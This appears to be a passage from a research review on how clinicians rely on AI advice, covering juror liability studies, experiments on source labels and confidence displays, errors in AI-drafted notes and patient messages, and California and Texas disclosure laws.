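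In this story, a physician who rejects the standard dose also gives an unusual one, so the first two rows mix the effect of disagreeing with the AI with the effect of departing from usual practice. Comparing physicians who gave the same dose separates the two. Among US adults in 2020, a physician who gave the standard dose scored 5.77 if the AI had recommended it and 4.55 if it hadn't. For the non-standard dose, the scores were 5.09 and 3.87. Following the AI's recommendation thus raised the score by 1.22 points for either dose, almost twice the 0.68 points gained by giving the standard dose.

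In every version of the story, the physician either accepted advice that was wrong for the patient or rejected advice that was right. The 2020 participants were thus more lenient towards over-reliance than under-reliance, as were the mock jurors who judged missed bleeds and cancers. Neither set of experiments shows that following an AI is safer than having no AI, since the chemotherapy story always included one and agreeing with the AI gave the radiologists no significant protection.

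The imbalance may be shrinking. Tobia and his colleagues predicted that any legal incentive to accept AI advice would strengthen as AI became more common. AI is now common, with more than 80% of physicians using it professionally, according to an American Medical Association (AMA) survey reported by Pennic (2026) in *AMA Survey*. But among US adults in the later study, the AI's support was worth only 0.42 points, about a third of its value in 2020. Tacconelli and colleagues describe their result as a replication, which is true of the pattern, but the much smaller effect deserves as much attention. Slightly different wording may explain part of the drop, or people may have become more used to the idea that AI makes mistakes.

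The German physicians rated a fictional colleague rather than making decisions themselves. They were more lenient than the lay groups overall, but they also gave lower ratings to a physician who had rejected the AI's standard advice. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that the physicians, like the lay groups, considered both the AI's advice and usual practice. The evidence that they considered usual practice is weak, because they rated accepting the two doses almost identically. The physicians came from four university hospitals, were fewer than planned, and may have had less courtroom experience than the experts courts normally appoint.

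### From jurors' verdicts to clinicians' decisions

Participants in the 2026 study read a description of the case and answered whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. They didn't discuss it with each other, although Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* describes the study as a mock trial in which jurors "deliberated". Jurors in a real trial would also hear experts for both sides, perhaps see the scan, and discuss the case before voting. Discussion could reduce the differences between the versions of the story, or enlarge them if an initial majority wins over the others. The patient was harmed in the stories, so the study can't show how often disagreeing with an AI leads to harm or a lawsuit.

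Few malpractice claims reach a jury, since many settle earlier. Tobia and his colleagues argue that jurors' views still matter because lawyers negotiate with a likely verdict in mind. Tacconelli and colleagues add that expectations about verdicts could reach clinicians through hospital policies, professional guidance and insurers. A radiologist who has never heard of a juror study might then still feel pressure to agree with an AI.

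The idea that such pressure changes decisions is an inference. It assumes that clinicians expect more blame for disagreeing and let that expectation outweigh their own reading of the scan. Surveys offer some support for the first assumption. In a European survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% of respondents thought the radiologist would be legally responsible for a bad outcome involving AI, and another 41% favoured sharing responsibility with the manufacturer. The same article cites a survey of breast radiologists in which more than half found fear of a lawsuit stressful. Researchers at Johns Hopkins also argued in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2025 that responsibility is shifting to the clinician, though this is expert opinion.

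*Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* reports a survey of 65 radiologists who read scans remotely with an AI that looks for bleeding in the skull. Half trusted the AI when it agreed with them, but only two trusted it when it contradicted their first impression. Only 12 considered its false alarms infrequent enough to be acceptable. Trust in the AI seems unlikely to make these radiologists change a reading, but a radiologist can also follow advice she distrusts because she is afraid to be on record against it. The survey didn't measure how often that happened.

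The experiment with kept and deleted results comes closer to testing for defensive agreement because it measured radiologists' decisions, but the effect was small and nobody could have sued the radiologists over their errors. Researchers could test this more directly by giving radiologists the same right and wrong AI results under different legal rules. For example, they could tell one group that a court would see any disagreement with the AI, and another that the law protected them if they disagreed in good faith. If defensive agreement is common, the first group should follow the AI more often, including when it is wrong.

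### The American Medical Association's call for protection

The AMA wants a legal rule of roughly this kind. On 9 November 2026, its House of Delegates adopted a policy to campaign for laws protecting physicians who decline to use an AI tool or follow its recommendation, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. The policy also holds that the vendor, manufacturer or distributor should be liable when a defective clinical AI product harms a patient. The AMA would also hold institutions responsible if they require staff to use such systems, according to a summary of an Axios report by the Russian news site Vesti.ru. One argument for the campaign is that a physician can't always trace how an AI reached its conclusion.

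The policy followed two other AMA documents that autumn. A framework published on 13 October covers AI systems that perform clinical functions. Kallur explains in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework* that it assigns accountability according to each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. Providers don't have to follow it. A second framework, from later in October, divides liability among physicians, developers and health systems. Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* that it also targets indemnification clauses, which can let vendors pass legal costs on to their customers.

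The juror studies give some basis for the AMA's policy of asking lawmakers to limit physicians' liability, though the AMA represents physicians and would be expected to support such limits. Mock jurors treated radiologists more harshly for overruling an AI that turned out to be right, and a clinician who expected that could feel pushed to accept advice she thought was wrong.

Protecting only physicians who decline AI advice could make ignoring the AI the safest choice when they are unsure. Physicians who followed wrong advice would still be liable unless the product was defective, and an AI can make mistakes without being defective. Ignoring the AI for this reason would reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance. Protecting reasonable decisions, whether to follow or decline advice, would avoid this.

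How much a law helped radiologists would also depend on its wording. The patient in the brain-bleed case sued because the radiologist missed the bleeding, and the AI's flag was evidence that the bleeding was visible. A law stating that physicians may decline AI advice might not keep that evidence from the jury, in which case radiologists would still have reason to worry about which AI results the hospital had saved.

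## Experiments that gave the same advice an AI label or a human label

Clinicians often see a notice that advice came from an AI before they decide whether to follow it. Two experiments with chest X-rays tested whether such a notice matters by giving physicians the same advice labelled as coming from either an AI or a radiologist. In the first, radiologists rated the advice lower when they thought it came from an AI, but the label made no significant difference to how often they followed it. In the second, the label made no difference to ratings, but physicians agreed with the advice slightly more often when it was labelled as coming from an AI. Clinicians' ratings of AI advice therefore seem to be a poor guide to whether they will follow it. However, both experiments could have missed a modest effect on decisions, and there is even less evidence on labels that state an AI's reliability.

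### Changing only the stated author

To isolate the effect of the label, researchers give everyone the same advice and change only its stated author, because advice from a real AI and a real radiologist would also differ in content and accuracy. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, used this method to test 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. All 265 practised in the United States or Canada.

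Human experts prepared all the advice, which gave findings and a diagnosis for each of eight X-rays. Some physicians read that it came from "CHEST-AI", a deep-learning model, and the others that it came from "Dr. S. Johnson", an experienced radiologist. Both were described as having a record on par with experts in the field. Each physician saw only one label, because people who saw both might have adjusted their ratings to fit their general views on AI.

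Every physician received correct advice on six X-rays and wrong advice on two. They rated each piece of advice from 1 to 7 on four questions: how much they agreed with the findings, how useful the findings were, how much they trusted the source, and whether they would consult it again. The average of these ratings is a measure of trust. The physicians also either agreed with the suggested diagnosis or gave their own.

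The paper's "diagnostic accuracy" outcome measures reliance rather than accuracy, because it depends only on whether the physician accepted the advice. Physicians who rejected a wrong diagnosis counted as correct, whatever they suggested instead.

### Lower ratings without a clear change in diagnoses

Radiologists rated the advice about half a point lower if they thought it came from an AI (p = 0.001). The other physicians rated it 0.22 points lower, which was not significant. The label had no significant effect on diagnoses in either group.

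Wrong advice had a much larger effect than the label. Of the radiologists, 28% followed both pieces of wrong advice and 28% rejected both, so the group followed wrong advice about half the time. The other physicians followed it about 62% of the time. Some of these errors would have happened without the advice, but nobody read the X-rays without it, so their number is unknown.

Wrong advice misled physicians even when they thought a radiologist had given it. Gaube and colleagues propose that physicians anchored on the suggested diagnosis and then looked for features that fitted it. In experiments like Dratsch's, where all the advice supposedly came from an AI, readers may therefore have deferred to the advice regardless of its source, and a colleague's wrong opinion might have misled them just as much.

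The label had no significant effect on diagnoses, but the estimate is imprecise. Read in the usual way, the coefficients in the paper's statistical model imply that radiologists rejected wrong advice about eight percentage points more often under one label than under the other. The 95% confidence interval runs from about four points in the opposite direction to 19 points in the same direction. The estimate for the other physicians is similar. The experiment therefore can't rule out an effect large enough to matter to patients. The published table doesn't make clear which label did better, so these figures can't show whether an AI label reduces or increases over-reliance.

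### A second experiment with only correct advice

The same group repeated the experiment with another 223 physicians, 106 of them radiologists, in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023). They used the same eight cases and two labels, but all the advice was correct. They also added arrows pointing to the abnormality on half of each physician's images. They analysed only six of the cases, because one patient had no abnormality to point to and a technical fault removed the arrows from another case.

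The table shows how the AI label changed ratings and diagnoses compared with the human label.

| Experiment and group | Quality rating (1 to 7) | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| 2021, radiologists | 0.53 points lower | No significant difference |
| 2021, other physicians | 0.22 points lower (not significant) | No significant difference |
| 2023, radiologists | 0.02 points higher (not significant) | 3.2 percentage points higher (not significant) |
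| 2023, other physicians | 0.04 points lower (not significant) | 4.2 percentage points higher (not significant) |

When both groups in the 2023 study were combined, the label did have a significant effect on diagnoses. For images without arrows, the odds of a correct diagnosis were 2.1 times as high with the AI label as with the human label (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 3.6). For a typical case read by a physician who wasn't a radiologist, this raises the chance of a correct diagnosis from about 85% to 92%. For images with arrows, the estimates imply a ratio of about 1.2.

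Gaube and colleagues report in their abstract that physicians rated AI advice higher than human advice, but their results don't support this. The combined estimate of the difference is 0.03 points on a seven-point scale (p = 0.77), and they acknowledge in their discussion that the label barely affected ratings.

Radiologists were also 0.32 points more confident in their diagnoses under the AI label (reported p < 0.0001). This p-value probably overstates the certainty, because the p-values for the separate groups are close to what one would get by treating every reading as independent, although each physician contributed six. In the model that covers both groups and accounts for the repeated readings, the difference was 0.19 points (p = 0.056).

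The advice in this experiment was always right, so more agreement could only improve accuracy. The result shows that an AI label may increase reliance, but not that physicians became better at judging the advice. If the label also raised agreement with wrong advice, it would increase over-reliance.

Gaube and her colleagues tried to explain why radiologists had a lower opinion of the AI in the first experiment but not in the second. They compared ratings of correct advice without arrows, which both experiments included. Physicians rated advice with the human label 5.28 in the first experiment and 5.26 in the second, but their rating of advice with the AI label rose from 4.96 to 5.28. The researchers suggest that physicians in the first experiment had noticed some wrong advice and were less forgiving when they thought an AI had given it. This is plausible, but the experiments took place two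 years apart with different people, and the second group averaged about four more years of professional experience.

### Dermatologists deciding on a biopsy

*Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues, 2022) describes a smaller experiment that measured more directly whether advice changed clinicians' minds. In it, 37 dermatologists judged from a photograph whether a skin lesion needed a biopsy. They first answered alone, using a slider that also showed how sure they were. They then saw a prediction from a real AI model, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human, and could move the slider.

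Participants changed their answers 29.7% of the time with the AI label and 29.8% with the human label. Accuracy rose from about 68% to 74% with both labels. The near-identical percentages are partly luck, because the experiment was so small that it could have missed an effect even if the AI label had doubled the odds of a change. Participants also didn't know the human adviser, whereas clinicians usually know the colleagues they consult.

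Most of the participants in the same project were members of the public, and labels did affect their decisions. They changed their answers about six percentage points more often with the AI label when dating paintings, recognising cities or guessing people's incomes, and about six points less often when judging whether a comment was sarcastic. These differences matched their expectations that AI would be better at the first three tasks and people would be better at detecting sarcasm. Participants who changed an answer moved it by similar amounts under both labels.

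Vodrahalli and colleagues conclude that people first decide whether to use advice, which depends partly on its source, and then decide how far to move towards it, which does not depend on the source. This could explain the weak effect in Gaube's experiments, since the physicians had read that both sources performed as well as experts and had little reason to prefer either. The dermatologists' results provide no real support for this explanation. The paper reports that the link between their beliefs and their use of advice ran in the same direction as the public's, but its table shows a non-significant link in the opposite direction.

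### Why a label can change opinions but not decisions

One explanation is how Gaube and her colleagues worded their questions. Two of the four rating questions mentioned the source of the advice, such as how much the physician trusted CHEST-AI, while the question about the diagnosis mentioned only the disease. A radiologist who is sceptical of AI could express her scepticism in the ratings and then judge the X-ray on what she saw.

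A rating can also move by a fraction of a point, whereas the physicians had to accept or reject each diagnosis. If an AI label makes a radiologist slightly less confident in the advice, she will change her decision only on images where she was almost undecided. She has also already read the suggested diagnosis, which may direct her attention to features that fit it, whoever she thinks wrote it.

Gaube and colleagues add that the ratings may not have reflected physicians' real attitudes, because some may have given the answers they thought a careful doctor should give.

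Trust and reliance do change together when clinicians can see that the advice is wrong. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a breast-imaging simulation, tested 20 radiology residents. When the AI's risk estimate was wrong, advanced residents had a median confidence in it of 1, compared with 3 among early-stage residents, and their odds of following it were less than a tenth of the early-stage residents' odds. Their extra training presumably lowered both trust and reliance by helping them recognise the error. A source label can lower a clinician's opinion of the adviser without helping the clinician recognise an error.

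In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) asked physicians to evaluate answers to patients' questions, some written by doctors and some by the language model GPT-3. Three physicians who knew the source gave the AI's answers lower marks for accuracy, strength and completeness. Six others who didn't know the source rated both kinds about equally. The comparison is weak because the groups were made up of different people and the three had already evaluated the AI's answers. Even a reliable result would only have concerned opinions, because the physicians made no treatment decisions. That limit is a reason not to judge a labelling policy by surveys of trust.

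### Confidence levels and accuracy statements

A source label and a statement of the system's overall accuracy are the same for every image, so a clinician can't use either to identify which advice is wrong. At best, either could make her check everything more carefully. A confidence level for each image could help her decide where checking is most useful.

Suppose an AI is right on 900 of 1,000 images. It reports high confidence on 800, of which it gets 776 right, and low confidence on the other 200, of which it gets 124 right. A clinician who always follows it makes 900 correct decisions. If she would get 150 of the 200 low-confidence images right by herself, she can ignore the AI on those 200 and make 926 correct decisions. With only a notice that the AI is 90% accurate, she wouldn't know which 200 images to read herself.

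The benefit depends on the AI being less confident when it is wrong, which isn't always the case. In the RadLE 2.0 benchmark, 16 AI models diagnosed 200 radiology cases and rated their confidence from 0 to 4. Many gave wrong findings with full confidence, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. Showing clinicians such ratings could make them rely too much on the AI.

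Researchers at Seoul National University Hospital examined model confidence in a study published in *Radiology* in August 2026. Ten readers diagnosed 100 chest-imaging cases with help from a large language model. According to RT Medical's *Expertise is what separates help from trap*, a vendor's blog post, the readers first read the cases without help and were then randomly assigned one of two models. GPT-5, which worked from radiologists' descriptions of the images, was right in 76% of cases, while GPT-4o, which worked from the images themselves, was right in 27%.

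AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports that higher model confidence was associated with 3.8 times the odds of "adequate interaction" between reader and model. The article doesn't define this outcome or mention whether readers could see the model's confidence. If "adequate" means accepting right suggestions and rejecting wrong ones, the association could arise even if readers ignored the confidence.

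In an invented example, readers accept 80% of suggestions regardless of the model's confidence. The model is right 90% of the time when confident and 50% of the time when not. Readers then respond correctly to 74% of the confident suggestions (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2) and 50% of the others. The odds of a correct response are 2.8 times as high for confident suggestions, even though the model's confidence didn't influence readers. The published ratio is higher, so it may include a real influence, but it can't show that displaying confidence helps readers reject wrong advice.

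A much larger analysis has the same problem. Patel, in a student research abstract from the University of Saskatchewan, analysed 40,285 decisions on treatment or follow-up by 227 radiologists who read chest X-rays with and without AI. The odds that they recommended either were almost 16 times as high when the AI's confidence was above its median. But a confident AI finding is more likely to reflect real disease, which radiologists would often have noticed anyway. The AI's presence was randomised, and adding it to the patient's history raised the odds by only 6%. That average could hide larger effects if AI led to more recommendations for some patients and fewer for others. To measure the influence of confidence, researchers would need to show the same advice on the same images with different confidence levels.

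The Seoul study also measured the quality of the model's written reasoning, which readers may take as a sign of reliability. Better reasoning seemed to make advice more persuasive whether or not the advice was right. It was associated with lower odds of rejecting correct suggestions (odds ratio 0.79) and higher odds of accepting wrong ones (1.71). In one case, GPT's wrong diagnosis of a chest-wall tumour came with reasoning that scored 4 out of 5, and four of the five readers accepted it. In another, the model correctly identified a fungal infection with reasoning that scored 5. Three of the five readers had been wrong on their own, and all five were right after seeing the model's answer.

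Readers' expertise protected against wrong advice better than the label did. Greater expertise was associated with roughly half the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion. In Pesapane's mammography experiment, the least experienced radiologists followed wrong AI recommendations in 41.7% of readings without heatmaps and the most experienced in 30.0%, according to AuntMinnieEurope. Hospitals trying to reduce over-reliance may therefore gain more from choosing who reads with AI than from rewording the label.

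None of these studies shows whether warning clinicians that an AI is unreliable would make them follow its wrong advice less often. Gaube and colleagues recommend displaying an AI's confidence, partly because physicians in their first experiment felt less sure of their wrong diagnoses than of their correct ones. They think physicians might be more likely to act on such doubts if the AI also showed uncertainty. The experiment did not test this recommendation, because no participant saw a confidence level.

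Experiments often give all participants the same statement about the adviser's accuracy. The physicians in Gaube's study all read that their adviser performed as well as experts, and Bernstein's radiologists all heard the same accuracy figure. These statements may have increased reliance on wrong advice, but there is no way to tell without a comparison group. Vodrahalli's project did vary the statement, though only for members of the public, telling different groups that the same advice on paintings was 65%, 80% or 95% accurate. In the 95% group, the confidence level of each piece of advice no longer had a significant effect on whether people used it. If clinicians respond similarly, a notice of high overall accuracy could lead them to overlook the AI's uncertainty about a particular patient.

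Mock jurors were more lenient after hearing an AI's error rates, but this doesn't show how the same figures would affect a radiologist who still has to decide.

### How large an experiment would need to be

In Gaube's first experiment, 138 radiologists each saw two wrong diagnoses. A sample of that size gave the experiment an 80% chance of detecting the label's effect on over-reliance only if the label changed over-reliance by about 17 percentage points or more. A much smaller effect could still matter in a hospital that reads thousands of scans.

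Suppose an AI label reduces the share of wrong advice that radiologists follow from 50% to 45%. For an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 0.05 threshold, the number of independent readings needed under each label is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.45 × 0.55) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,560.

Readings by the same person are not fully independent, because some people are more easily misled than others. The shares of radiologists who followed both, one or neither of the wrong diagnoses in 2021 imply a correlation of about 0.12 between a person's two readings. The table uses this correlation to estimate how many radiologists three possible designs would need.

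| Design | Wrong advice per radiologist | Radiologists needed |
|---|---|---|
| Each sees one label | 2 cases | About 1,750 |
| Each sees one label | 20 cases | About 510 |
| Each sees both labels | 20 cases, 10 under each label | About 140 |

The last design needs the fewest people because it compares each radiologist with herself. But each radiologist must read 80 images if the AI is wrong on a quarter of them, and 200 if it is wrong on a more realistic 10%. Radiologists who see both labels may also guess the purpose of the experiment. Showing the two labels in sessions several weeks apart, as Bernstein did with messages about keeping and deleting results, would make that less likely.

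An experiment this sensitive would also need a reliable standard for judging which advice is wrong. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) found that conclusions about reliance changed with the reference standard, even when the participants, images and AI outputs were the same. It recommends reporting over-reliance separately for false negatives and false positives. Combining them could hide the fact that a label prevents unnecessary scans but leads radiologists to miss more cancers.

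Gaube and Vodrahalli compared an AI label with a human one, but a hospital normally chooses between labelling AI output and leaving it unlabelled. Clinicians who see an unlabelled mark on a scan will often guess that software made it, so adding a label might change their decisions even less than it did in these experiments. The effect could be larger for text, where the reader may have no other way of knowing that AI was involved.

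## Labels on notes and messages that an AI has drafted

An AI-drafted visit note or reply to a patient becomes part of the patient record, usually under the name of the clinician who signs or sends it. In a 2025 simulation, physicians missed the errors in about two-thirds of the faulty drafts even though they knew that an AI had written them. Clinicians think less of a colleague who uses AI, so she has a reason to hide that use if colleagues can see the label. No known experiment has tested whether later readers check a note more carefully if it carries an AI mark.

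### From the conversation to the signed note

An AI scribe is software that listens to a consultation and writes a summary for the patient's file. *Implementation Evaluation of an AI Scribing Tool in the Ambulatory Setting* (Ketchersid, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes how one works at the University of California, Davis. The physician asks the patient's permission, then starts the scribe from a phone or tablet app before the consultation. The software turns the conversation into a structured draft in the electronic health record.

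The physician then reworks the draft. The Davis scribe left out any medical history that nobody had mentioned aloud, and physicians found it little help with the physical examination. One physician writes a preliminary note before the visit, partly from an earlier note, and afterwards copies the AI's text underneath. Others fill the gaps with template text. According to *For the record*, a review of AI scribes, most of the systems in one comparison required clinicians to copy and paste the draft into the record.

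The sign of AI authorship probably usually disappears when a note moves from the AI scribe's window into the patient's record. In the scribe's window, the clinician knows that software wrote all the text. In the record, that text is mixed with sentences she typed or carried over from an earlier visit, and once she signs, she is listed as the author. A later reader may still find a line about consent, since one Davis physician mentioned having to document the patient's permission, but that line doesn't show which sentences the AI wrote.

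Some information about how much physicians edited an AI draft can be kept outside the record. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a two-month pilot with 31 physicians and 7,545 notes. The scribe's vendor reported what percentage of the text the physicians had edited, but a specialist who receives one of those notes has no such figure.

A language model can draft replies to messages that patients send through a clinic's portal. The clinician edits or replaces the draft before sending it, and the patient sees a message from her doctor. More than 100 US health systems already use generative AI to help clinicians with their inboxes, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*.

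A more durable mark is technically possible. HL7, which writes standards for exchanging health data, has drafted a guide called *AI Transparency on FHIR* that lets a system tag an item of data as influenced by AI. The tag covers any influence by any kind of AI and can apply to an item as a whole, so a note that an AI wrote entirely and a note to which it contributed one sentence could carry the same tag. HL7 wants users to be able to see that AI was involved and then look up the details. The guide is still at the trial-use stage, and clinicians will see the tag only if their software displays it.

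### Faulty drafts that physicians sent to patients

Biro and colleagues tested how well physicians correct AI-drafted replies to patient messages in a simulation study published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. They recruited 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore–Washington area, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal*. Each physician reviewed and edited drafts answering 18 messages, and four of the drafts contained errors.

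Two of the errors were factual: a misspelt medication name and outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. The other two were failures to recognise an emergency. One draft overlooked signs of a possible blood clot, and another treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

| Result | Physicians (of 20) |
|---|---|
| Missed the error (each of the four drafts) | 13 or more |
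| Sent the faulty draft without any edits | 7 to 9, depending on the draft |
| Corrected all four drafts | 1 |
| Said they trusted the AI's performance | 18 |
| Considered the drafts safe to use | 15 |

On average, the physicians caught the errors in only a third of the faulty drafts. Their decisions affected no real patients, and the sample was small. A hurried physician might mistake ketoacidosis for a stomach bug even without an AI draft, and the simulation had no group that wrote replies without one, so it can't show how many of these mistakes the AI caused.

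For each faulty draft, at least 13 physicians missed the error, but no more than nine sent the draft unedited. So at least four physicians per draft edited the text but left the error in. A hospital that counts edits as proof of careful review would overestimate how many errors its clinicians catch.

All the physicians knew that an AI had written the drafts, so an "AI-generated" label would have added no information. The simulation therefore can't show whether labels help physicians who don't know the source. Physicians who took the drafts for a colleague's work might have missed more errors, or fewer. But these physicians still missed errors even though they knew the source. As with source labels on diagnostic advice, the same notice on all 18 drafts could not have shown them which four to correct.

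Biro and his colleagues suspect that the physicians' attention dropped because most of the drafts were fine. If so, a permanent label would probably lose its effect in the same way. A more specific warning might do better, such as software highlighting a medication name that doesn't match the patient's prescriptions. That would catch the misspelling but not the missed ketoacidosis, where the draft left out a needed warning.

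AI-drafted replies to real patients also need correcting. A Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 portal conversations found that AI drafts often missed clinical context, according to Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026).

Review may work better for visit notes than for replies to portal messages. *For the record* cites research in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A physician reviewing the note of her own consultation can compare the draft with what she remembers. When she answers a portal message, she has to work out from a few lines what might be wrong with the patient, and the draft has already suggested an answer.

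Evidence from AI scribes in daily use is weaker. *Ambient AI in primary care* reports a survey of British general practitioners, 141 of whom used scribes. Of these, 44% said they found errors in 10–30% of the documentation. Asked how much of the documentation they corrected, 41% said nearly all of it and 16% said a tenth or less. These are self-reports, and they can include only the errors the doctors noticed. According to *From authoring to editing*, a paper on how trainees should use AI scribes, the published evidence doesn't show whether reviewers are good at finding errors or whether they review the notes at all.

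### How clinicians rate a colleague who uses AI

The clinician's colleagues can also see a label that stays on a note after signing. *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making* (Yang, Dai et al., 2025) tested how they might react. In August and September 2024, 276 clinicians at Johns Hopkins hospitals each read one of three randomly assigned versions of a story about a physician who assesses a patient with diabetes and recommends a new drug. The physician used no generative AI in the first version, used it as the main tool for the decision in the second, and used it only to verify her decision in the third. The recommendation was the same in all three.

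| How the physician used AI | Clinical skills (1–7) | Competence (1–7) | Healthcare experience (1–5 stars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 5.93 | 5.99 | 4.48 |
| To verify her decision | 4.99 | 4.94 | 3.72 |
| As the main tool | 3.79 | 3.71 | 3.08 |

All the differences between the three versions were significant, even after correction for multiple comparisons. Describing the AI as a verification tool recovered only about half of the loss. The clinical-skills score was the average of answers to two questions, one of them about how appropriate the recommendation was. Answers to the two were closely correlated (0.86), so clinicians probably considered the same drug a worse choice when an AI had been involved.

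The participants thought AI could be of some use, rating its ability to help ensure an accurate assessment at 4.30 out of 7, slightly above the midpoint, and that of a version customised for Johns Hopkins at 4.96. Even so, they seem to have given the physician less credit for a decision she had reached with help.

This creates an incentive to hide AI use. Suppose a hospital adds an "AI-assisted" line to a note only if the clinician ticks a box. If colleagues react as they did in the experiment, their esteem for a clinician who ticks it will fall by one or two points on a seven-point scale. Clinicians who rely on AI most have the strongest reason to leave the box empty. Readers could then no longer assume that a note without the line was the clinician's own work. If clinicians could also choose the wording, many would probably write that they had used AI for verification, however they had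 actually used it.

If notes and messages drafted by an AI were marked automatically, clinicians could no longer choose whether to disclose its help, but they would still have the same reasons to hide it. A clinician who worries about her reputation might stop using a tool that helps her patients. Or she might paste in an answer from a chatbot outside the hospital's system, which would leave the hospital with no record of the AI's involvement.

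It is uncertain how strong the incentive is in practice. The invitation went to a mailing list of about 4,000 clinicians, and 123 people started the survey without finishing it, so those who completed it may not be typical. They gave opinions about an invented physician, and the survey did not measure whether clinicians hide their use of AI or refer fewer patients to colleagues who admit to it. The scenario also concerned a treatment decision, and colleagues may mind much less if an AI only wrote up the visit. Attitudes may also have softened since 2024, now that most American physicians use AI at work.

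### Whether later readers check a marked note more carefully

The closest evidence on later readers comes from the interviews at Davis. Between May and September 2025, Ketchersid and colleagues interviewed 25 physicians, seven of whom had never used the scribe. A few said the scribe had made them trust other people's notes less. One, after a bad experience with the scribe, said it "contaminates my opinion of what I'm getting from other providers". Another had received a primary care note recommending treatment that would normally need a surgical specialist, and suspected the signing physician had left the AI's text uncorrected.

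One physician second-guessed notes that looked like pure AI output, because not everyone proofreads them, but sometimes found more information in them than in colleagues' very short notes. Another worried about a "telephone effect" in teaching hospitals, in which the AI wrongly records the answer to a student's question and a supervising physician who never heard the conversation signs the note.

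These are opinions from one health system. The interviews don't show what the physicians did about their doubts, and the study doesn't report whether the notes carried a formal mark. A reader who doubts a note might phone the referring physician or repeat a test, which could catch an error. She might also ignore accurate information, which would leave the patient worse off than if the note had carried no sign of AI.

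Some extra caution about AI-drafted notes seems justified. Researchers from the US Veterans Health Administration gave recordings of five standardised primary care visits to 11 AI scribes and 18 human clinicians, according to UW Medicine (2026). EMJ's *Doctors Make Better Clinical Notes than AI Scribes* reports that 30 raters scored the human notes higher in all five cases. The raters didn't know who had written each note, so prejudice against an AI label can't explain the gap. However, later readers normally see notes that a clinician has reviewed, and careful editing might close the gap.

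Without a label, readers have to guess whether an AI drafted a note, and they may guess poorly. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, licensed mental health clinicians read psychological advice written by an AI or by experts. They guessed the source about as well as chance, yet gave higher ratings to advice they believed an expert had written. Believing that an expert wrote the advice may have raised their ratings, or they may have assumed that advice they liked came from an expert. Either way, readers who distrust AI-drafted notes but can't recognise them will often doubt the wrong ones.

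A mark on AI-drafted notes could help a specialist choose which notes to check, as long as those notes contain more errors than others and not every note is AI-drafted. In a hypothetical example, she receives 1,000 notes and has time to check 100 of them against the original test results and prescriptions. An AI drafted half of the notes, and serious errors occur in 10% of those and 5% of the rest. If she picks 100 notes at random, she can expect to find seven or eight with errors. If she picks only marked notes, she can expect to find ten. If an AI drafts all 1,000, every note carries the mark, so it no longer helps her choose.

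That situation may come soon, since everyone interviewed at Davis expected AI to become ubiquitous in health care. Marking only the passages that the signing clinician left unchanged would stay useful for longer. Some errors would still go unmarked, because several physicians in Biro's simulation edited a faulty draft without correcting the error.

The effect of a mark would be fairly simple to test. Researchers could give clinicians the same set of notes, some with a planted error, and mark half of them as AI-drafted. They would need to record how often clinicians opened the underlying results and which treatment they chose, for both accurate and faulty notes.

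### What the laws in California and Texas reward

California's AB 3030, which has applied since 1 January 2025, covers messages to patients about their health that a clinic or hospital produces with generative AI. Under the codified text in Counsel Stack's *California § 1339.75* (2024), a written message must open with a prominent disclaimer that an AI generated it, and must explain how to reach a human. Neither requirement applies if a licensed or certified provider has "read and reviewed" the message. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) still described the disclosure requirement in August 2026.

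The exemption lets clinics omit the disclaimer from messages that someone has reviewed, which is probably valuable to them. In Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, 1,455 survey respondents preferred AI-written replies to human ones by 0.30 points on a five-point scale. But when respondents were told who had written a reply, they were less satisfied with the AI's replies than with a human's. A clinic that wants satisfied patients therefore has a reason to have someone read every message so that it can omit the disclaimer.

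The statute doesn't define "read and reviewed" or require any record of the review. A physician who glances at a draft and sends it unedited may well qualify. If physicians reviewed 100 faulty drafts and performed as they did in Biro's simulation, they would correct about 33 and send the other 67 with the error and without a disclaimer. Without review, all 100 would go out with the error and the disclaimer. Review is still safer unless the disclaimer leads patients to catch at least a third of the errors themselves, which seems unlikely for something like ketoacidosis. A clinic could review drafts and also include the disclaimer, but the law provides no incentive to do so.

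Texas took a different approach. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1188*, in force since 1 September 2025, allows practitioners to use AI for diagnostic purposes, including treatment recommendations, only if they review all records created with it. They must also disclose the use of AI to their patients, even if they have reviewed the records. Counsel Stack's 2026 copy of the state code, *Artificial Intelligence in Electronic Health Record*, has the same conditions for use. A second Texas law from the same session also requires disclosure, according to the Texas Academy of Family Physicians' notice *New Texas laws require health care providers to disclose AI use*.

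| | California, AB 3030 | Texas, SB 1188 |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | AI-generated messages to patients about their health | AI used for diagnosis or treatment recommendations |
| Effect of a clinician's review | Removes the disclaimer | Meets a condition for using the AI |
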